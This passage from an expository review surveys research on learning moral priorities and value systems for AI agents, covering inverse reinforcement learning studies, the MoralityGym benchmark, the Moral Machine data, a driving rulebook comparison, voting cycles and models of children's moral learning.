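|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is slower, because the fuel saving makes up for the lost time. Under a strict ranking with efficiency on top, the driver would have gone through the city centre. The weights can't be interpreted without the grounding. If fuel were measured in units half the size, every number in the sustainability column would double, and the same driver's weights would become 4 and 1.

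To learn the grounding, the method needs experts who compare two sequences of actions with respect to one value and say how far apart they are. Knowing only which sequence is safer, for example, would not be enough, because the weights multiply sizes. Each comparison is a number between 0 and 1 from the Bradley-Terry formula, used here to measure a degree of preference instead of a probability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if a neural network fits these numbers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the sequences, then the totals it learns differ from the true ones only by a constant. Real experts could hardly supply such exact numbers, so the paper suggests asking them for ratings on a scale and converting those. After the grounding is learned, maximum-entropy IRL finds each person's weights from their behaviour.

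The first test simulated a firefighter in a burning high-rise who can take actions such as evacuating occupants, containing the fire and preparing equipment. *Professionalism* favoured good firefighting practice, and *proximity* favoured saving lives above all else. After training on 10,000 pairs of sequences, the learner had a grounding that agreed with the true one on more than 98% of new pairs. The researchers then simulated six firefighters with different value systems, and the learner recovered all their weights to within about 0.002.

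The second test had drivers choosing routes through 714 road segments, in a network modelled on part of Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. For all ten kinds of driver, the learner ended up choosing the same routes as the driver, apart from ties. Yet it got some of the weights badly wrong, as in this case:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
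| Driver's weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Fast roads save both time and fuel, so an agent can't tell from the routes which of the two a driver cares about. For a driver who doesn't care about fuel, the learned weights still predicted preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes, including bad ones, 95% of the time. They would do worse if fuel consumption no longer depended on speed, because an agent with these weights would sometimes take a slower road to save fuel.

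In both tests, the researchers gave the learner a large advantage: the exact frequencies with which the simulated person's policy leads to each action in each state, as if it had watched an unlimited number of journeys or fires. They compared learning the weights from the true grounding with learning them from the learned grounding, and the small errors in the learned grounding made hardly any difference. They did not run a competing algorithm.

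### One grounding and several groups

If half a community puts honesty first and the other half puts obedience first, a single set of weights describes it badly, because the average may match nobody. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn one grounding that the whole society shares and a separate value system for each of several groups. The learner receives an upper limit on the number of groups, but not the actual number or who belongs to which group. It learns from simulated people who compare pairs of action sequences, saying which one better serves each value and which one they prefer overall.

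The researchers judge the result by counting *discordance*, the share of pairs that two orderings rank differently. They use it to define three measures:

- **Coherence** is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared grounding and each person's own view of what serves a value.
- **Representativeness** is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and the value system of their group.
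- **Conciseness** is the discordance between the two most similar groups.

If the groups' value systems get 4 in every 100 of their members' preferences wrong, for example, representativeness is 0.96. Giving everybody a group of their own would push it towards 1, but then some groups would hardly differ and conciseness would fall towards 0. The learner therefore makes the grounding as coherent as it can, and subject to that tries to minimise

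(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

It works in a cycle:

1. Put each person in the group whose value system best predicts their answers.
2. Adjust the grounding and the groups' weights to fit the answers better, with priority for the grounding. Merge groups whose weights are nearly the same.
3. Let an agent act in the simulated world on the groups' weights, ask people about the sequences of actions it produces, and go back to step 1.

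An older method by some of the same researchers uses only the first two steps, with occasional random changes to avoid getting stuck. The newer method adds the third step because a reward fitted to old recordings can be wrong for behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

One test had 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems between them. The other had 28 simulated drivers with 14 value systems, who traded off reaching a destination, keeping pedestrians safe and having a comfortable ride. The table compares the full method with the older one and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns several values from preferences but doesn't look for groups, so the researchers sorted the agents into groups afterwards. It lists coherence separately for each value.

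| Test | Method | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Older method | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.163 |
| | PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.067 |
| | Full method | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.049 |
| Drivers | Older method | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.051 |
| | PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 0.031 |
| | Full method | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.044 |

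The full method represented people best in both tests. It found four groups of firefighters in eight runs out of ten, and the correct five in the other two. For the drivers, it used four to six groups to cover 14 value systems. It did worst on comfort, where it disagreed with the drivers about a quarter of the time. The older method scored highest on conciseness because it used too few groups. Agents trained on the rewards it learned behaved incompetently in both worlds.

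Even with the full method, just 47% of the firefighter groups ended up with a policy that made one of the best possible trade-offs between the two values, although most of the others came close. Some groups with different weights behaved identically.

The number of questions is a more practical problem. With Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' settings for the firefighters, the learner stops 400 times to ask 11 people about 300 pairs of sequences, for a total of 1.3 million judgments. Simulated firefighters can answer that many questions without getting tired or changing their minds, but the researchers say that real applications will need fewer.

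The researchers gave all the simulated people in each test the same grounding, so high coherence shows that the learner can recover a shared meaning where there is one. They expect near-agreement on grounding in fields such as medicine, but people in other settings may not agree. Two shop assistants might both rank No-deceit highest but disagree about whether saying nothing about a defect counts as deceit. A learner that assumes a shared grounding would probably treat this as a difference in priorities and put them in separate groups.

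The designers also chose what the values mean. In this version of the firefighter task, containing a fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while attacking it aggressively without the equipment ready earns 0.3 and 0.7. The learner recovers those numbers very well, but it would do so equally well if the columns had other names, so its scores are no evidence that firefighters would call this professionalism.

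### Agents that learn from one another

The demonstrators in these studies know their values from the start, but in a community, many of the people a newcomer watches are still working out the rules themselves. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, with agents that share an orchard and a river. Apples give reward and grow back faster when other apples are nearby. They grow back more slowly as the river gets dirty, and cleaning it takes effort. Markings show which land belongs to whom, but nothing physically stops an agent from taking a neighbour's apples.

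The rules are either prohibitions, such as not taking apples on someone else's land, or obligations with a trigger and a deadline. When the river is more than 30% polluted, for instance, an agent in the role of cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. A newcomer starts out thinking every rule unlikely. It sees everything the others do and can calculate what they would do if they cared only about apples, so an agent that walks past free apples is evidence of a rule. The newcomer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

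P(rules | actions) ∝ P(actions | rules) × P(rules)

Suppose a learner gives the rule about neighbours' land a 5% chance of existing, and expects an agent to leave a neighbour's apples alone 90% of the time if the rule exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each time the learner sees an agent leave the apples alone, the odds that the rule exists triple, and after five times the probability is 93%. If it then sees one agent take a neighbour's apples, the probability drops to 65%, so the rule is still more likely than not.

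A newcomer then obeys the rules it considers probable enough, or tries a set of rules chosen at random, with more probable sets more likely to be chosen. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that newcomers learned an established population's rules this way with orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from punishment by trial and error. The rules also survived as novices replaced experienced agents. Groups that began with different beliefs about the rules settled on a stable set.

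The way these agents settle on rules is a little worrying, because each assumes that all the others know the rules for certain. When one agent follows a rule on a guess, its neighbours think it knows the rule and become more likely to comply, and the first agent then takes their compliance as confirmation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption may be false, but defend it because it spares agents from working out what everyone else believes. Agents do reach agreement quickly this way, but the process doesn't favour useful rules over pointless ones, since by their analysis any set of rules is stable if agents believe in it firmly enough and mind enough about breaking it. If several artificial agents in one workplace learned from each other as well as from the staff, they could come to treat their own guesses as the staff's wishes.

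These agents learn which rules exist but not which ones take priority. When two obligations are active at once, an agent deals with whichever was triggered first. If the woman with the noon appointment followed this principle, she would keep the appointment and then go back for the injured stranger.

### Acting on a ranking that is already known

An agent could have the right ranking and still act badly. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this by supplying the ranking. The benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In one, the trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever, which sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five.

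An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each rule. The benchmark combines these with weights so steep that a gain of 0.01 on one rule outweighs everything below it. For two rules the weights are 200 and 1. This is the trick of imitating a ranking with weights, and it works here because the benchmark ignores differences smaller than 0.01. The formula gives these totals for the two possible orders of "do not harm anyone by your own hands" and "minimise deaths":

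| Action | Deaths | Own hands first | Fewest deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the third column, saving two lives raises the total by only 0.002. The total can therefore be near 1 even when performance is terrible on every rule except the top one. Rosen and colleagues also report performance on each rule separately.

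Four agents were trained with standard reinforcement learning methods, and a fifth moved at random. One of the four learned only from the reward for reaching its goal quickly and unharmed. The other three also received a moral cost that encoded the ranking. One of these subtracted the cost from its reward, and the other two used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, respectively, to try to keep the cost below a limit. The table covers 14 combinations of ranking and scenario type.

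| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations in which it beat the random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.051 | 0.955 | – |
| Goal reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 | 2 |
| Cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Cost limit, CPO | 0.470 | 0.906 | 12 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | 0.786 | 0.996 | 14 |

The agent that pursued only its goal tended to protect itself and let people die. In one scenario that called for self-sacrifice, it scored 0.192 while the random agent scored 0.955, probably because random movements seldom push anyone in front of a trolley.

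The three agents with the moral cost all had the same ranking in numerical form but behaved very differently. In a scenario where the agent could save others by sacrificing itself or by pushing someone, they scored 0.261, 0.642 and 0.972. An agent that had learned a community's ranking perfectly could therefore act on it well or do worse than chance, depending on how its developers trained it to use the ranking. These were small agents trained from scratch on grids, so the scores don't carry over to language models.

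Rosen and colleagues wrote the rankings themselves, drawing on moral philosophy and psychology. One ranking puts humans above animals and animals above robots. No two rules can share a rank, and the researchers admit that this leaves out tragic dilemmas between duties of equal force.

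## Data from people: conduct in a game and stated judgments

Researchers can learn people's priorities by watching what they do when helping someone means giving something up, or by asking them what somebody else should do. Watching shows what people put first when they have something to lose, but researchers can't stage a fatal crash to see how drivers respond. They can ask about a crash or any other conflict, though the people answering have nothing at stake.

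### Sharing onions in an online game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could learn a cultural group's level of altruism by observing its members. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to help more.

The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about preparing meals against the clock. Each player controlled a chef who put three onions in a pot, waited for the soup and delivered it for 10 points. A second chef worked in the other half of the kitchen and had much further to walk for onions. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves to save the other chef the trip, but this took time away from making soup.

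Each of the three rounds lasted a minute. Players had the easy side of the kitchen in the first and third rounds and the hard side in the second. In the second round, half of them had a partner that left onions for them, and the other half had one that never did. The partner was always a computer program, though the players didn't know it.

In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Players within each group varied much more than the two averages differed, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. If the amounts in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time. An agent that predicted one person's behavior from the group average would often be wrong.

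Women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The effect of gender was about twice as large as the effect of cultural group. Oliveira and colleagues report that the difference between the cultural groups remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and political orientation.

In the third round, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Players who had received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute with a helpful partner changed people's conduct by at least as much as the two groups had differed. What an agent learns about a group could therefore depend heavily on when it watches.

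### What the agents learned from the players

The researchers applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the first round only. Their data were the 2,958 times a player picked up an onion and took it somewhere, including 476 times the player gave it to the other chef. A small neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of the game from 18 numbers describing, for example, the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the shared counter. One agent learned from the Latino players and another from the White players.

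The other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the agent trained on White players, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1. Oliveira and colleagues also calculated a *sharing ratio*, which divides the average reward along a route that ends in sharing by the average reward along a route that ends in cooking. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher ratio.

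It also had the higher ratio in six new kitchen layouts, with no further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. This shows that the learned rewards carry over to other kitchens. But the ratio measures how much an agent values sharing, not how many onions it gives away. Also, no people played in the new layouts, so the two groups of players might have behaved alike there.

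The researchers then moved the agents to a different task. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both have expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step and receive a salary now and then, but the first agent's salary is much larger. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate one unit. The researchers matched "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand, and kept the reward values from the game. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

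That result is weaker evidence of generalization than it may seem. The researchers supplied the link between onions and money, which is arguably the hardest part. The reward also depends only on whether each agent has any money left, so a rich agent loses no reward by giving some away unless it later runs out. As Oliveira and colleagues point out, nobody has checked whether Latino and White people differ in this way when they donate. If they don't, the agents have learned something about a cooking game that isn't true of the groups in general.

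Conduct can change with the setting even when the stakes stay the same. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The stakes in the onion game were also very low. Sharing lowered players' points but not their pay, which was the same however many soups they delivered. The researchers acknowledge that the group difference might change if sharing also lowered pay.

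A learner that looked for a strict ranking would probably have missed the difference between the groups. Each soup takes three onions, so both groups put far more onions in their own pots than on the shared counter. For both groups, the ranking that contradicts the fewest of these choices puts one's own cooking above helping. The groups differed in how often they helped instead. A weighting can represent that difference, and so can the gradual learning algorithm, whose ranks shift.

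Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that the method should scale with the amount and variety of data about a culture. A company could then adjust a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The experiment involved only one kind of generosity and two groups, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when several values conflict.

### Forty million judgments about crashes

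The largest collection of stated moral judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

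The website presented dilemmas in sessions of 13, drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because these factors varied randomly, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over the others.

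The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', so visitors spared the young roughly three times in four when a dilemma set the two against each other. But this average can't show how any one person chooses. Everybody might favour the young three times in four, or three quarters of people might always favour them and the rest never do. A ranking could describe each person perfectly only in the second case.

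Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, and found three clusters:

- **Western**, which includes North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern**, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern**, which includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for saving the young and for saving people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. About 493,000 visitors gave details such as their age, income, religion and politics, and none of these reversed any preference. People disagreed mainly about how much each consideration matters, and a learner that records only the direction of each preference would miss that disagreement.

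The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect more than the habits of people who take online quizzes. Visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans, and visitors from more unequal countries distinguished more between rich and poor characters.

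### Learning one person's values from a few answers

A visitor who completes one session answers only 13 questions, too few to reveal much about nine preferences. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) also used the answers of other people in the same group to estimate the visitor's preferences.

Their model gives each person a set of weights on features such as "young", "doctor" or "crossing on red". The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights on the features of those it saves. The model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between the two outcomes' values into the probability that the person chooses to swerve.

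A new second level treats each person's weights as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the group's average weights. The model learns the average, how widely people vary around it, and which weights are correlated. If people who value babies highly usually value pregnant women highly too, the model can use a person's weight on babies to estimate their weight on pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues drew samples of four to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew. A version that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The full model was also more accurate than versions that gave everybody the same weights.

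A similar method could help an agent that has just joined a workplace. If it had never seen a particular colleague choose between a promise and an order, it could start by assuming that they would do what most colleagues do, and revise that assumption as it got to know them. But it would wrongly attribute the majority's priorities to a dissenter until it had seen enough of that person's behavior to correct the mistake.

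All of these models assume that people add up weights. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compared such models with a neural network on Moral Machine dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians. The network predicted people's answers better, but adding features to the simple model closed much of the gap, so the original model had mostly been missing considerations that people care about. A ranking learner would have the same problem if its list of constraints were incomplete.

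### Testing a ranking on drivers' judgments

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, used human judgments to compare a ranking directly with weights. They showed people pairs of videos in which a simulated car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The 65 annotators, who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

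Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing any of these answers. It ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, and put rules such as staying in lane near the bottom. It left a few pairs of rules unranked, so it gave no ranking for 118 pairs of videos. Its ranking matched the crowd's choice in 78.9% of the other pairs.

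For the full comparison, the researchers used a small decision tree to settle the pairs that the rulebook left undecided. The other methods used the same 14 rules but learned from the crowd's answers. They included logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers tested these methods on situations that were not in the training data.

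| Method | All pairs | Pairs on which the crowd split 60–40 or closer | Pairs on which more than 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for gaps | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Weights (logistic regression) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median annotator agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time. Overall, the ranking did about as well as the weights, with a difference well within the margin of error, even though nobody had fitted the ranking to the data. On this evidence, a strict order of priority is a reasonable first description of what people consider good driving.

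The rulebook still fails in some cases. In one pair, the first car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above keeping a safe distance, so it rated the first car better, but all 14 annotators preferred the second. They evidently thought a small breach of a more important rule was better than a large breach of a less important one, which a strict ranking can't allow. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold, which the data could help to set.

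The learned weights failed more seriously when a car had to hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred that it hit the vehicle, but both the logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. A method that learns only from data can get an important priority wrong and still score well, because most of its test cases don't involve that priority. The rulebook got this case right because the experts had put the rule protecting pedestrians at the top.

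Some disagreements were not about the order of the rules. In another pair, the rulebook penalised a car for passing too close to pedestrians on the sidewalk, but none of the 14 annotators favoured the alternative, in which the car changed lanes to avoid them. The annotators probably cared about pedestrians as much as the experts did but had a different idea of how close is too close. Ranking the rule lower would have fixed this case but made others worse.

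The videos sometimes did not show clearly whether the car had hit anything, and the other road users never reacted to the car. Helou and colleagues tested a ranking that people had written and left learning the best ranking from the data to later work.

### Whether people act on their judgments

None of these studies recorded both the judgments and the conduct of the same people, so they can't show how closely the two agree. In the onion game, the researchers could easily have asked players before the first round how many onions a considerate chef should share, then compared the answers with what the players did.

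There is some evidence that people take the questions seriously. Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 Americans answered more slowly when the model predicted a close decision, which suggests they were not clicking at random. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the charity and would be affected by the results, compared organizations that could receive a donation. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their answers about 90% of the time.

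But predicting someone's next answer is different from predicting what they will do, and their answers may also change over time. Awad and colleagues thought judgments about self-driving cars might change once the cars had killed real people, because an identified victim affects people differently from a drawing on a website.

If people's words and conduct conflict, a learner has to decide which reveals their priorities. Suppose most employees say that nobody should deceive a client, but most of them deceive one when a manager insists. Their conduct ranks Obey above No-deceit, while their stated judgments rank No-deceit first. The judgments make it more plausible that the employees acted from fear or weakness. They don't prove this, because people may also say what sounds respectable, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to answers as well as actions.

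Having both kinds of data is still better than having only one. When people's conduct in the game matches their stated judgments, it is less likely that fear produced the conduct or politeness produced the answers. The learner can ask people about any priorities on which the two differ before acting on them.

### When a community has no single ranking

Even perfect information about everyone's priorities may not give an agent a single ranking to follow. Suppose a community has three equal-sized groups, each with its own strict ranking of three constraints.

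| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No-harm | No-deceit | Keep-promises |
| B | No-deceit | Keep-promises | No-harm |
| C | Keep-promises | No-harm | No-deceit |

Two thirds of the community (groups A and C) put No-harm above No-deceit, and two thirds (groups A and B) put No-deceit above Keep-promises. If the majority's preferences were transitive, No-harm would come above Keep-promises, but two thirds (groups B and C) put Keep-promises above No-harm. Each person's order is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a *majority cycle*.

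An agent might have to choose between lying, breaking a promise and letting somebody come to harm. Two thirds of the community could prefer breaking the promise to lying, two thirds could prefer allowing the harm to breaking the promise, and two thirds could prefer lying to allowing the harm. The agent could hold two votes, one between a pair of options and another between the winner and the third option, but the result would depend on which pair it started with.

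A learner can't solve this problem by choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. If each group faces each of the three conflicts once, there are nine choices. The rankings of groups A, B and C each contradict four of them, and the other three possible rankings each contradict five, so the three groups' rankings tie for best. More observations of the same community wouldn't break the tie. Sorting people into groups, as some of the simulated learners did, would recover all three rankings, but the agent would still have to choose one of them when its action affects everyone.

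Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that can always rank the options in a dilemma. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to fit a set of weights to each person, with a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry, and then averaged the weights into a single model. When a self-driving car faces a dilemma, the system gives each option a total score and picks the highest. Because all the scores are on one scale, the system can't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers also proved that, for this averaged model, most of the familiar voting rules would accept the same option as a winner, so there is no need to choose among those rules.

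Averaging removes the cycle by accounting for how much people's weights differ. If each group in the example gives its constraints weights of 3, 2 and 1, every constraint averages 2 and the three tie. If group A's weights are 6, 4 and 2 instead, the averages become 3 for No-harm, about 2.7 for No-deceit and about 2.3 for Keep-promises, which is group A's ranking. But in models of this kind, doubling all of a person's weights means only that the person answers more consistently. Group A's ranking would therefore be adopted over the objections of a two-thirds majority because its members answered more consistently, which doesn't seem like a good reason.

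It is unclear how often cycles happen in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their averaged model with an election among the individual models, and the two picked the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. With two options, an election is just a majority vote, so the majority disagreed with the averaged model in 1.8% of those dilemmas. A cycle among three outcomes requires such a disagreement on at least one of the three pairs, so at that rate no more than about 5% of trios of outcomes could form one.

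That is reassuring, but it describes the models and not the people whose answers they were fitted to. The system fitted 23 weights to about 14 answers from each person, so very different weights would usually have fitted the same answers. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few to model individuals accurately. People may also divide more evenly over promises, honesty and obedience than over whether to save a child or a cat.

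### Whether popular preferences should decide

In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, the philosopher Wright argues that the Moral Machine's results are "largely irrelevant" to what a self-driving car should do. Wright draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of justice, which others may rightfully force a person to obey, and ethical duties, which they may not. A car that hits one person to save another uses force against someone who never agreed to it, so it must respect everyone's equal rights. Most people's preference for saving the young, the fit or the rich gives it no right to kill anyone else. If two legal duties conflict because the car will kill someone whatever it does, Wright holds that the law must revise the duties until they are consistent.

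The researchers who collected and used the data partly agree. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They note that German guidelines from 2017 prohibit distinctions based on age, and argue that a government that adopts such a rule should know how many people will object when a car kills a child. Noothigattu and colleagues would let their system decide only when legal constraints do not settle the matter.

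That last safeguard doesn't fully answer Wright. Where the law gives no rule, the system would still take a person's age, sex and profession into account, and someone with a low score would have good reason to complain. Designers could delete those features, but then they would be deciding which of the public's preferences count.

A better reply is that most conflicts between moral rules don't involve force or legal rights. Wright mentions a person who could easily save a drowning child but has promised to meet someone for lunch, and treats this as a conflict between two ethical duties. The woman with the noon appointment is in much the same position. Contracts are legally enforceable, but the law has no rule for when a shop assistant should reveal a colleague's secret or when a friend should break a lunch date. An artificial assistant that handles secrets and appointments can't find the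 answers in a statute, but the judgments of the people it works for are evidence of what they expect of it.

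## How people acquire moral priorities

Children learn which moral considerations come first without anyone giving them a list. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations which suggests that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children and mostly just say "no" or "don't". Children must therefore learn many of their priorities by watching what people do, as an artificial agent would. An engineer who understood how children do this could try to build a machine that learns the same way. Knowing whether children end up with a ranking would also help, because a method that looks for a ranking can succeed only if people have one.

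### Learning whose interests count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a computer model of how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. The model starts with a selfish agent, which cares only about its own welfare, and adds other people's welfare to the sum:

value of an outcome = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (α₁ × first person's welfare + α₂ × second person's welfare + …)

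The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about others overall. Each α is the weight the agent gives to one person. The calculation is recursive because one person's sum can include other people's sums, so an agent can also care about the people its friends care about.

Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone they might meet, so the model derives these weights from six principles: concern for oneself, for relatives, for one's own group, for everybody, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The agent finds the α for a particular person by adding the weights of all the principles that connect the two of them, plus a number φ for feelings that no principle explains, such as love. The value of γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself.

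Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on relatives, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on everyone. The last column below gives the smallest benefit to the other person that would justify her giving up one unit of her own welfare.

| Other person | Principles that apply | α | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | Relatives, group, everybody | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| A stranger from her group | Group, everybody | 0.3 | 2.2 |
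| An outsider | Everybody | 0.1 | 6.7 |

She gives her sister's interests more weight than an outsider's, but not absolute priority. If seven outsiders each stood to gain as much as her sister, their combined interests would outweigh her sister's.

A learner must infer such weights from choices. In the simulations, it watches people decide whether to give up some welfare so that somebody else gains more, or which of two others should receive a benefit. It calculates how probable each choice would be under different weights, using the same exponential formula as the maximum-entropy models, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The inference is *hierarchical*, meaning that the learner estimates each person's weights together with their group's average, as in Kim and colleagues' later model of Moral Machine visitors.

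Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a society of 20 agents in two groups, in which each agent had one relative. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by its own family and group. It soon estimated their weights well but remained unsure about the other group's. It quickly worked out who belonged to the cooperative community but was slower and less accurate about which pairs exchanged favours. The amounts at stake were new in every choice, so copying past behaviour would not have worked.

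The learner had much cleaner evidence than a child has. Its data included how much welfare each option gave each person, and the agents did follow the six principles it searched for.

### Choosing values and changing them

Knowing other people's weights doesn't give the learner any values of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners want their values to resemble those of the people they care about, which they call *external alignment*. The learner picks the weights that minimise

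sum over people of α × (sum over principles of (own weight − that person's weight)²)

A child begins with a strong attachment to one caregiver, represented by a high φ, so the child's weights move towards the caregiver's. If the caregiver cares about the group, the child starts to value other members and moves towards their weights too. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment ended up with their caregiver's values, and those with a weak one ended up near the group's average. Learners who also admired somebody with impartial values became more impartial, whereas a demagogue could make them less so.

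External alignment can only spread or mix values that somebody already holds. To explain how new ones arise, the model adds *internal alignment*, in which the learner tries to make its principles agree with its feelings. It minimises

sum over people of (α − total weight of the principles that apply to that person)²

Suppose the woman in the table falls in love with an outsider, which adds a φ of 1. Her principles give him a weight of 0.1, but she values him at 1.1. Giving more weight to everybody would narrow this gap, but it would also make her care more about every other outsider. Increasing the weight on relatives or on her group wouldn't help, because he belongs to neither. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with. They acknowledge that people can also resolve such a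 conflict by redefining their group to include the person, or by caring less about that person.

A simulation of moral change started with a society that favoured relatives and its own group. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When agents chose this person at random, the results depended heavily on how many of them formed attachments. At 5%, the society changed very little. At 15%, it shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations, and at 25% the shift took three. When agents mostly became attached to those they already dealt with, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake the narrower ones, even at 25%. Without internal alignment, the society hardly changed at all.

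In one simulation, a society that began with impartial values did not become narrower when its members formed attachments within their own groups, because their principles already covered those people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". The name is too optimistic, because the simulation included only positive attachments. In another simulation, an impartial learner who came to hate someone narrowed her concern to exclude that kind of person.

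The simulations show that a learner of this kind could acquire a society's values and sometimes change them. They don't show that children learn this way, because no children took part and the researchers set the attachments by hand. The model covers whose welfare counts but leaves out rules such as keeping promises, though an appendix suggests how to add them.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their learner to a child acquiring a language by ranking the constraints of Optimality Theory. But the learner ends up with weights rather than a ranking, because the model measures everything on one scale. They cite psychological research in which people treat some values as impossible to exchange for others. Those people may have something closer to a ranking, which the model can't represent.

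### The case for an innate moral grammar

The learner in these simulations starts with its six principles. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) argues that people are also born with moral principles. The theory follows the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children can learn a language quickly because they are born with the principles all languages share. Hauser and Dwyer have defended similar views of morality.

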